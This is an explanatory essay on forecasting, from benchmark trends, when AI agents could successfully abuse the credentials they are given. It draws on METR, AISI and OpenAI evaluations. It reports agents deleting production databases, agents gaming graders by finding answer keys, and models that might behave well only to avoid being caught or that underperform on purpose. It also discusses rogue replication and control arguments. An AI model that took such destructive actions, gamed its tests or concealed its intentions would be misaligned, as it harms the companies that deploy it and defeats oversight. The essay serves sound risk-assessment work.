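# Forecasting from skill-score trends when AI agents could abuse their permissions

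## What is being forecast, and the scores it starts from

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, changing files and sending requests over a network. Companies give agents accounts, passwords and access keys because the work requires them, but an agent could also use these to do harm. Capability forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do a particular thing, usually by extrapolating the trend in test scores across successive models. Forecasters can apply this to permissions to estimate the date from which agents could reliably use their access against the people who granted it.

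Suppose a coding agent has held the credentials to a company's customer-facing production systems for a year and has never misused them. The company is deciding whether to trust it further. The clean record is evidence of restraint only if the agent could have misused the credentials successfully. How much the company can conclude from the record therefore depends on when abuse became possible, and nobody observed that date.

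Any agent with broad enough access can do some kinds of harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* attributes the deletion to a single request, which was enough because the agent had found an access token with a broad scope. Fortune (2025) had reported a similar case the previous summer, in which, according to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any change to it. The PocketOS deletion was a mistake, and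 nothing in the Replit report shows an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Such deletions take no skill worth forecasting, but a forecast matters for abuse that requires a chain of steps, each of which can fail, while people may be watching.

### Could and would

An agent abuses its permissions when it uses its access for ends that its principals, the people or organisations it works for, did not authorise. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses a related concept, sabotage, in which a model uses its powers inside an organisation to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Abuse of permissions need not raise this risk, but it requires an unauthorised end, whereas sabotage can be inadvertent.

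Permission abuse also differs from two skills that security tests measure, vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into working unauthorised behaviour). An agent that already has access may not need either skill.

Abuse is feasible if an agent that tried it could succeed with a stated reliability under stated conditions, whether or not the agent would try. The conditions include its access, the monitoring around it, and the time and computing power it may use. Without them, a claim that abuse will become feasible is too vague to be given a date.

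METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes the same distinction in different terms, sorting the facts into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). Feasibility covers means and opportunity, and restraint concerns motive. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. A forecast of when abuse will become feasible therefore has to specify which kind of abuse it covers.

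### Two ways to get the date wrong

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is of a kind that would abuse its access whenever it could do so successfully. If abuse is not feasible, a well-disposed agent and an ill-disposed one both leave a clean record, and the 10% stays at 10% however long the record grows. If abuse is feasible, and an ill-disposed agent would have shown itself within the year with probability 80%, then Bayes' rule puts the chance after a clean year at

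0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.02.

The numbers are invented, but they show both errors. A company that dates feasibility too early counts the year as informative when it was not. It puts the risk at 2% when 10% is still the right figure, and credits the agent with restraint when the agent was simply unable to abuse its permissions. If the company then widens the agent's access, or extends the same trust to a more capable successor, it has no evidence to support that decision.

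If the company dates feasibility too late, it keeps relying on the agent's incompetence after the agent has become able to abuse its access, which leaves customers exposed. The company also treats the months in which the agent could have abused its access and did not as uninformative, when they should have lowered its estimate of the chance of abuse.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first report on trends, the UK government noted that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, and that early signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, in the same round of results, the best models could manage the early stages of copying themselves to other machines, such as obtaining money and computing power, but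 struggled with the later stages. The models' good behaviour in these tests is therefore little evidence of how agents that can manage the later stages would behave.

In its own risk report, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because its predecessor worked in high-stakes settings without warning signs. Anthropic says this argument holds only because the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and was closely observed. It also acknowledges that a model might behave well for months because it judged the consequences of being caught too serious, in which case its good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic considers this very unlikely at the current frontier without intermediate failures that would have revealed the problem. For such a model, the 80% in the arithmetic above falls towards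 zero, and the clean year becomes uninformative again even though abuse was feasible throughout.

An agent that overrates itself may try and fail, and failed attempts leave traces, so a clean record from before the date still has a little value as evidence. The better the agent can judge its own chances, the less value that record has.

### Three families of scores

Forecasters start from scores on sub-skills, the separately tested abilities that abuse of permissions would draw on, because nobody has a score for the abuse itself. The tests fall into three families.

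Cyber tests are the oldest. They are built from capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 of them from professional competitions. In one, the agent receives the source code of a small website with a login page, and has to find the weaknesses in it and retrieve the string from a running copy. The puzzle can also be given as five graded questions that guide the agent through it. In a sample run, OpenAI's GPT-4o got four of them right, including the last, which asks for the string itself. That run scores 0.8 if graders average the questions and 1 if they count only the last, so its position on a graph depends on the scoring method. *Cybench* measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without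 the guiding questions, the agents of 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which an agent must complete a whole chain of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

Autonomy tests measure whether an agent can complete a task of many steps without help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which the agent receives an account with a cloud provider and has to rent a server, install an open-source language model on it and confirm that the model produces text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups its autonomy tasks into basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. These scores are relevant to abuse because permissions are of little use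 to an agent that loses track of its credentials halfway through a task, as one of the 2023 agents did.

The third family, time horizons, converts results on many tasks into a single length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The underlying tasks can be ordinary security puzzles, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a fixed allowance of text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. METR publishes a similar series for software work. Time horizons appeal to forecasters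 because minutes and hours, unlike percentages, have no upper limit, although the supply of long tasks is limited.

A model's score depends partly on the tester's choices, as the same AISI tests show. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, was therefore about 60%; its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would be higher. The token budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on the tasks behind its time horizons and up to 100 million on the ranges, where it found that a larger budget would probably have helped. Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. A test reaches saturation when scores are so close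 to the maximum that it no longer separates models. AISI reports that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

Scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that reached correct answers by finding the answer key or satisfying the grader through a shortcut, which inflated their scores. Testers can also underestimate an agent if they don't elicit its best performance. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

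### Why forecasters extrapolate

The obvious alternative is to build a realistic company network, instruct an agent to misbehave in it, and see whether it succeeds. Testers do something close to this, and AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, shows the difficulties. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with stronger defences than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it on its first use, according to an AISI passage quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Each run cost little (a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra), but the range was expensive to build, and a model could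 already solve it by the time it was ready. The test therefore dates the capability only to somewhere between one model and the next.

It was also artificial, though not always in ways that made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats: no human defenders, the models' safeguards switched off, no cloud services, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test also differs from permission abuse because the models began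 without credentials for the network and had to break in, whereas an agent that abuses its permissions already has access.

Direct tests can be hazardous too. AISI runs some of them under conditions its *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. After agents in one such test took sustained action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced the return of most testing only in October. The delay is even longer when the question involves human users. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that large studies of harmful capability can take months, while models advance from week to week. It proposes predicting a new model's result from cheap benchmark scores, chosen separately for each kind of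 harm. Full studies would be kept for spot checks and for cases where the prediction crosses a set limit.

That is a sensible division of labour if the easily measured scores track what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the relationship between measurable scores and its own target, general intelligence, unclear. The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. His objection counts against reading a time horizon as a measure of work in general, but it matters less when the abuse in question is itself well defined and easy to check, such as retrieving a protected file. AISI, which publishes such trends, states that its evidence does not show when AI will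 reach any particular threshold.

### The 2023 evaluations

An early attempt at direct testing already showed its limits. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, at the organisation that became METR, tried to measure how far language models were from "autonomous replication and adaptation", which meant earning money, acquiring computing power, installing copies of themselves and coping with setbacks, all without human help. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a language model.

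The researchers chose tasks easier than replicating in the wild, so an agent capable of that should have solved most or all of them. Failing them was therefore strong evidence that an agent lacked the ability, though passing would have proved little. To measure ability separately from willingness, a human overseer rewrote any refusal as a statement of intent and let the run continue. In one run of a simulated phishing task, this happened ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

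The agents did badly. They succeeded completely in nine of 48 runs, all nine on the four easiest tasks. In the phishing run, the agent researched the wrong person, produced an unconvincing web page and got stuck clicking the wrong element. Another agent, asked to make sure its controlling program always restarted, issued a command that would have shut down that program if it had been running on the same machine.

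Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, but warned against assuming that future agents would be too. Better tools and prompts, further training or a larger base model could each change the result, and the tests gave no good assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, a hundred times the effective computing power. They knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs improved continuously with scale. Their suggested remedies included tasks on which performance does rise continuously, cheaper tests that evaluators could run more often, and extrapolations of progress over time from a larger set of tasks.

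Forecasts of feasibility take the last of these routes. For the coding agent with production credentials, the forecaster first sets a threshold, the test score at which abuse would count as feasible, then fits a curve to the best scores of successive models and reads off when it crosses that threshold. The forecaster must also allow for the test's ceiling, because the curve will flatten once the test runs out of hard tasks, whether or not the models have stopped improving. No single score covers every step of the abuse, so the forecaster must combine scores for different skills. An agent that finds every flaw but abandons its plan after an hour would fail. Finally, the forecaster must decide how reliable the agent needs to be. One success in ten attempts may be plenty for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but far too few if the first failure sets off an alarm.

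## Choosing the score at which abuse counts as feasible

A fitted trend gives a date only where it crosses a threshold, so the date depends heavily on the threshold chosen. If the best time horizon doubles at a steady pace, doubling the threshold postpones the date by one doubling time. Suppose one forecaster decides that abuse becomes feasible once agents can complete five-minute tasks, and another sets the threshold at 20-hour tasks. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 240, or almost eight doublings. METR compares its measurements with two trends, one that doubles every seven months and a more recent one that doubles every four. Using the same data and the same curve, the two forecasters would get dates more than four and a half years apart on the slower trend and more than two and a half years apart on the faster one.

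Both forecasters can be right, because acts of very different difficulty count as abuse.

### A claim with five blanks

A usable threshold specifies what outcome an agent could bring about, with what permissions, how reliably, within what budget and against what defences.

The permissions set the starting point. An agent with write access to a production database already has access that an outsider might need days of work to gain. The outcome sets the end point, and small changes in its wording can make the task much harder or easier. Deleting a database may take one command, while copying it so that nobody notices for a month may take far more work. Reliability is the chance of success that the forecaster requires, usually 50% or 80% because testers report those figures. The budget covers running time, tokens and the number of attempts. Defences include approval steps, monitoring, backups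 and the people who respond to alerts.

The outcome can be hard to define. METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could sabotage work inside an AI company, but left this question out of its November 2025 report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR explains that it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer.

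After filling in all five blanks, the forecaster can estimate how long a skilled person with the same access would need, and compare that with a time horizon. The estimate should be for someone new to the system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of METR's human times come from contractors who had never seen the system they worked on, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, while an administrator who built the system might need far less.

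The table fills the blanks in three ways for the coding agent with production credentials. The entries are rough illustrations.

| | Destroying or copying data within reach | Moving to another system | Running an operation for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Write access to the customer database | An ordinary account on the company network | An ordinary account |
| Outcome | The data are gone, or a copy is outside the company | Control of a system the account does not cover | Control of several systems, kept up for weeks |
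| Reliability | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Budget | One attempt | A few attempts over several days | Weeks of running time |
| Defences | No approval step; staff read alerts the next day | Ordinary security settings; nobody watching live | Staff who investigate alerts and withdraw access |
| Newcomer's working time | 5 to 30 minutes | Several hours to several days | 100 hours or more |

### Data within reach

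An agent needs only a very short time horizon to destroy or copy data it can already reach. METR put the 80% horizon of GPT-5 at 26 minutes and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 30 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 80 minutes. A five-minute act is shorter than the low end of that interval. By these figures, such abuse was feasible by the second half of 2025 at the latest, and the simplest deletions were feasible earlier, since a single request can be enough, as it was at PocketOS.

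Extrapolation therefore doesn't help with this kind of abuse. It became feasible on the day the company gave a capable agent the access, and the company can look up that date. The clean year in the opening example is evidence of restraint here, but only if the agent would have gained something by deleting or copying the data.

Changing one blank can invalidate this conclusion. If the copying has to stay hidden from a competent security team, the agent must learn what the team monitors and work around it, which raises the newcomer's time from minutes to hours or more.

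### Another system

The closest published test of whether an agent can get from an ordinary account to a system it has no rights on is AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. Reaching only one neighbouring system might take a fraction of that time. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in six. The best agents had therefore passed 50% on a task at the upper end of this case, though nobody was defending the network.

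A threshold in hours is imprecise for any one network. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent whose horizon equals the estimated time for this company's network could therefore succeed every time or never. The forecaster needs to know what kind of work the move involves as well as how long it takes.

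### An operation over weeks

AISI notes that some real attacks take human experts weeks. Three working weeks is 120 hours, but METR warns that measurements from its current tasks are unreliable above 16 hours. A threshold of 120 hours is therefore more than seven times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably.

Some abuse that lasts for weeks is still a short task. METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Similarly, an agent that repeats a ten-minute action every day for three weeks needs a ten-minute time horizon and enough consistency to avoid a mistake on any day. The task is long only when each step depends on what the agent found earlier, and when defenders keep changing the situation.

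There may be no test for this kind of abuse yet. Even AISI's hardest range has no human defenders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides when a model needs stronger safeguards, lists "Long-range Autonomy" among its research categories. The term covers carrying out a long sequence of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack. OpenAI has set a capability threshold for cybersecurity but not for long-range autonomy. A forecaster who wants a date for this kind of abuse must either extend the trend beyond what existing tests can check or build a new test.

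### Harmless tasks that stand in for abuse

Most scores come from benign analogues, which are harmless tasks that require the same steps as the abuse. To test whether an agent could steal a database, a tester can ask it to move a dummy database to a new server. To test whether it could take over a neighbouring system, the tester can hide a string on a simulated one and ask the agent to retrieve it. METR's software tasks resemble the abuse less closely, and measure only whether an agent can sustain progress on a long technical task.

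For data an agent can already access, its ordinary work may serve as the analogue for abuse. An agent that migrates databases and deletes old tables has already shown that it can copy and delete data. Its work record doesn't show whether it could do so unnoticed, because honest work rarely requires concealment.

Analogues can make abuse look harder than it is. An agent in a cyber range has to gain access that a deployed agent already has, and it starts without the documentation, message history and familiarity with the code that a deployed agent may have. OpenAI described its cyber results for GPT-5 as probable lower bounds because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

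They can also make abuse look easier than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made what METR calls catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In AISI's range, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alerts had no consequences for the model. In a real network, an agent might lose its account after one clumsy attempt.

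METR concludes that benchmark projections are rough upper bounds on what agents can do in the world, because real work is messier than test tasks. OpenAI treats its scores as lower bounds, because its elicitation is imperfect. Both have a point, but which correction matters more depends on the act, so no single correction factor fits every case. Copying a database with valid credentials is about as tidy as a test task, so the discount for messiness should be small. It should be large for an operation that lasts weeks against people who respond.

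### Arguing that a system is unable

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) already provided a method for setting thresholds. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable cyber harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template makes an inability argument, which AISI describes as a claim that a system isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable level of risk.

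The developer begins with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a person with technical training but no security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the risk models with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then picks proxy tasks, which in this example are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.

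Evaluators set the threshold by measuring how non-experts and "cybersecurity apprentices", the next tier up, score on the puzzles with only internet search. If a non-expert using the model would still score below an apprentice, the model has not lifted that person into the higher tier, and the claim of inability stands. This ties the score to something observable, but Goemans and colleagues concede that study volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. They also warn that the argument could fail if commercial pressure leads evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly, if skills add up to more in combination than the separate scores suggest, or if a model underperforms on purpose. They suggest conservative thresholds as a remedy for weak elicitation.

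The template needs changes before it fits abuse of permissions. Goemans and colleagues consider people who use a model as a tool, and leave models that act on their own to later research. If the agent itself is the attacker, the rule about starting with the easiest risk model means starting with an agent that uses its production credentials to delete what it can reach. Agents can already do this, so an inability argument fails, and the developer has to rely on the agent's safeguards or its disposition not to abuse its permissions.

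An inability argument also assumes no defences, since it claims that the system could not abuse its permissions even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues use the term "control argument" for the weaker claim that the system could not do so given the existing safeguards. An inability argument may therefore fail well before abuse becomes feasible in a closely guarded deployment.

The template treats each claim as true once it is supported, without assigning it a level of confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an attempt to assign one to a cyber inability argument and reports that it was hard to quantify.

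A low threshold gives an early date, which suits a company deciding when to add safeguards. But the same date would lead the company to count an agent's clean record as evidence of trustworthiness too soon, when the agent may still be unable to abuse its permissions. A company making both decisions needs two thresholds. An agent crosses the lower one as soon as nobody can show that it is unable to abuse its permissions, and the higher one only when someone has shown that it is able to.

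### METR's bound on the next six months

METR has tied its conclusions more explicitly to a time horizon. Its reports on OpenAI's models consider two dangerous outcomes: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which a system acquires and defends the resources it needs to run independently of people. Either would be far harder than deleting a database.

According to OpenAI's summary of the August 2025 evaluation, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 and thought both outcomes unlikely. It expected them to remain unlikely through some further development, such as a step no bigger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. The horizon had grown by half over that step, from an hour and a half, so the same proportional increase again would have brought it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The assessment gave a margin in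 capability but did not give a date by which models would exceed it. METR later said that such assessments should refer to calendar time or computing power instead, to avoid circularity.

METR's November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max projected horizons six months ahead. The model's own horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, within the August margin. METR resampled its data many times. From each sample it estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown and how long the newest model's horizon was, then extended the growth forward. It allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model in-house 60 days before the release. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

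METR believed that most other versions of the calculation would give a horizon under 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either outcome. The worrying level was therefore above 20 hours at 50% reliability. METR expected the horizon at 80% reliability to be about a quarter as long.

METR calculated the 20 hours but used judgement to decide that 20 hours was too little. It reasoned that a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, since checking a program in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write. Replication would have to continue despite fraud investigators and the police. METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI about permissions and defences, including that the model performed no security-critical functions without some human oversight. In setting the bound, METR also assumed that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough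 or unusually large increase in computing power.

The bound appears to have held for OpenAI's models, if cheating counts as failure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's June evaluation of that later model gave 11.3 hours, still below the worst case for April. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its test. In November, the same choice moved the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR scores cheating as failure because it wants to measure honest ability at the task. That choice is less clearly right for a threshold on abuse, since an agent that reaches a goal by a route its testers had forbidden has done something like abuse.

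The bound covered only OpenAI's models. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker in February 2026. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview measured in that range. If so, it exceeded the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for OpenAI, but the measurement was too uncertain to show whether it was above or below 20 hours. A company using Anthropic's agents that spring could not have relied on the November figure.

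### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI describes its cyber thresholds in words instead of hours. Its *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

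- develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security controls, protection against misuse before any external release, and protection against the model's misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

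These definitions specify the outcome and, loosely, the defences. They don't specify a reliability or budget, and experts have to decide what "many" and "reasonably hardened" mean. The tests behind them imply some of the missing values. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which is a lenient standard if a single failure would alert the defenders. OpenAI has also broadened its description of High. The framework refers to automating operations, while a later statement also includes a model that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions.

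OpenAI has not relied on scores alone to decide which models to treat as High cybersecurity risk. It placed GPT-5 below that level in August 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI did not treat the newer model as High either, but it began planning as though each new model might be. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High, a classification it made as a precaution.

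On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a set of newer problems. In assessments led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in well-protected software and made working exploits from them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could no longer make an inability argument 25 days before it claimed that Astra had the ability. The gap was this short partly because OpenAI was investigating intensively, and it could last much longer where nobody investigates.

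OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached Critical, after delaying parts of its development and judging the strengthened safeguards sufficient (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It had required those safeguards to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users, with monitoring that could quickly detect and contain such actions. A company forecasting abuse by its own Astra agent would have to count that monitoring among the defences, and OpenAI's Critical designation does not show whether the agent could get past it.

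## Fitting a curve and reading off a date

After choosing a threshold, the forecaster fits a curve to past scores and extends it to that threshold. The type of curve depends on how the test is scored. Forecasters fit an exponential to time horizons, which can keep growing, and an S-shaped curve that levels off near the top to percentages, which can't exceed 100. Either way, the forecaster has to choose a past period and assume that progress will continue as it did then.

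### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. METR had found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, so METR could place very different tasks on one scale of human working time.

To build the scale, METR takes the geometric mean of its contractors' times on successful attempts at each task. This gives one unusually slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Since January 2026 the suite has contained 228 tasks, in about 80 families of similar tasks.

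METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each model's results. A post on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives the equation. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance p that a model completes a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks from a large family count for less, so that twenty versions of one puzzle do not dominate the result. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2^β, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

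Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any reliability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 26 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.84. With that β, the curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

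If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR expected when it set its bound in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much flatter curve, with horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. No fixed factor converts one horizon into the other, so a forecaster who needs 80% reliability should use the 80% series.

### How wrong a horizon can be

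The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy ones. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons were up to 35% shorter and their 80% horizons up to twice as long.

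Failures on longer tasks can distort the fit too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. When METR released the current suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR expects this noise to raise the best models' 50% horizons and to lower 80% horizons generally. Forecasts of abuse at 80% reliability that rely on the published horizons will therefore probably give dates that are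 somewhat too late.

METR also found a mistake in its procedure. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### From horizons to a date

The forecaster next takes the models that set a record when they came out and plots their horizons against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. The date is then

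date = start + doubling time × log2(target / current)

Here "start" is the release date of a recent record-setting model and "current" is that model's horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the target, so a target four times the current horizon is two doublings away, and a target eight times the current horizon is three doublings away.

METR chose an exponential after testing alternatives on data from models released between 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also argues against fitting a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, because their growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to guess at a ceiling, but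 it also means that forecasters can't use the fitted curve to anticipate a slowdown.

Errors in the current horizon usually affect the forecast date less than errors in the doubling time. METR's own correction cut horizons by at most 20%. A cut of that size puts the target another 0.32 doublings away, which delays the date by about a month if the doubling time is 89 days. An error in the doubling time repeats with every doubling, so its effect grows with the distance to the target.

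A very uncertain starting value can still shift the date a long way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months at 89 days per doubling. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. One of the method's main authors had already warned, in METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

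The date also refers to public releases, and developers have their models earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An agent working inside a developer could therefore cross a threshold months before the date predicted for public models.

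### Which years to fit

METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period chosen. The same series of 50% horizons gives a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Suppose the target is a 50% horizon of 120 hours, the threshold used earlier for an operation lasting weeks. In January, METR reported a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The target is 22.5 times as long, or about 4.5 doublings.

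| Models fitted | Doubling time | Date of a 120-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | April 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | December 2026 |

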